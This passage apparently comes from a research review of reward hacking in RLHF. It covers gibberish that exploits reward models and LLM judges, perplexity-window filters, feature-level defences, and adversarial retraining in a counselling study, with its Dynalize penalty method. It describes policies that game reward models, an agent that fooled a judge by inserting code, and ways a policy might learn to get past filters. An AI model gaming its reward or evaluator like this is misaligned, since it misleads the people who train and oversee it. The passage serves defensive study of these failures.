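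That checker wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Another checker, which gave its verdict directly, showed no sign of being exploited in a similar run. Reward models that output a score directly are more like the second checker, so there is less reason to worry about them. But the Skywork models also score directly, and a dedicated search easily found ways to exploit them.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites GLM-4.5 and Olmo as recent work that omits the KL penalty. In a summarisation experiment in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a stronger penalty kept a small policy closer to its starting point but limited its exploration. A better reward model may reduce the need for a penalty. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes fine-tuning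 a reward model to avoid overrating unfamiliar responses. Policies trained against this model did better without a KL penalty than with one, whereas removing the penalty badly hurt policies trained against the ordinary reward model. This is encouraging, but training an ordinary policy against a reward model is a much weaker test of it than searching through gibberish.

This reassurance doesn't apply when outsiders supply the text. If a company uses a reward model to rank submissions or filter data, someone could feed the model gibberish directly.

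### Filters and other defences

Zhang and colleagues tested no defences. An obvious one is to reject text with high perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts it. *SCI-Defense* (2026) uses such a filter against text designed to manipulate rankings by language models. GPT-2 scores the text in ten-token windows, and the filter rejects it if any window's perplexity exceeds a threshold, so a long, natural passage can't mask a short nonsense string.

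A filter that averages perplexity over the whole response could pass repetitive gibberish and reject good but unusual writing. In examples from *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a repetitive passage had one of the lowest perplexities, while a well-formed sentence that used "carrot" in an odd way had the highest. Scoring separate windows should be more reliable, because strange strings are surprising when they first appear. This approach would still need testing on code and less common languages, and a policy trained with the filter in place could learn to get past it.

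In one training run described in *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned to fool an LLM judge by inserting increasingly complex code into its actions. The researchers stopped the exploit by adding a simple, general check on style.

Other defences change how the reward model processes a response. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into distinct features, to find and correct the features behind reversed rankings. Its tests covered paraphrases, added phrases such as a claim that the response is safe, and trigger words planted through poisoned training data. *HARVE* was tested on 1,203 pairs covering 13 patterns of reward hacking. Both methods worked well on these problems, but this is weak evidence that they would withstand an attacker that can search for new ones.

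### New attacks on retrained reward models

Adv-RM's own attack stopped working after two rounds of retraining, and Tamber and colleagues found only partial protection against an attack left out of training. Baldo and colleagues use a more realistic test, in which a new policy searches for flaws in a reward model already retrained on earlier exploits.

Baldo and colleagues trained their original reward model for counselling on about 30,000 pairs based on clinical psychologists' annotations. While a policy trained against it, a separate language model read samples of the replies every five steps and listed bad habits that the reward model seemed to encourage, such as asking several questions at once. It found 20 of these habits. The researchers then made about 15,000 new pairs, each with a chosen reply that had none of the habits and a rejected one that had at least one, and retrained the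 reward model on both sets.

The reward model's accuracy on the test set was 78.48% before retraining and 78.61% after. If the two versions rank 15% of pairs differently, as assumed for the earlier studies, distinguishing a change this small from chance would take about 350,000 test pairs. A new policy trained against the retrained model still hacked it. The policy's reward kept rising while its score on MindEval, a benchmark of mental health conversations, rose and then fell. Most of its undesirable behaviors differed from those in the first run.

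Retraining seems to have repaired many of the known failures without improving accuracy on ordinary pairs or preventing new exploits. Baldo and colleagues required each chosen reply in the new pairs to score in the top quarter under the original reward model, which may partly explain these shortfalls. Some of those replies probably scored well because of flaws that weren't on the list, and the new labels would have taught the retrained model to keep rewarding those flaws. Having psychologists choose the better replies would have been a fairer test of adversarial training.

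Baldo and colleagues had more success with penalties that change during policy training. Their method, Dynalize, keeps a list of habits, subtracts 0.5 from a reply's reward for each one it contains, and updates the list as new habits appear. With the original reward model, the policy averaged 3.84 on MindEval over the last quarter of training, compared with 3.39 without the penalties. Dynalize also helped with the retrained reward model. But it can only penalise habits that have already appeared, and it needs another language model to check every reply.

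No one appears to have published a test of the gibberish attack on an adversarially trained reward model. A good test would retrain a reward model on gibberish from one of the attack's two versions, then train a new attacker against it using the other. If the new attacker's gibberish still scored above GPT-5's answers, the retraining would have taught the model to reject only one kind of gibberish.
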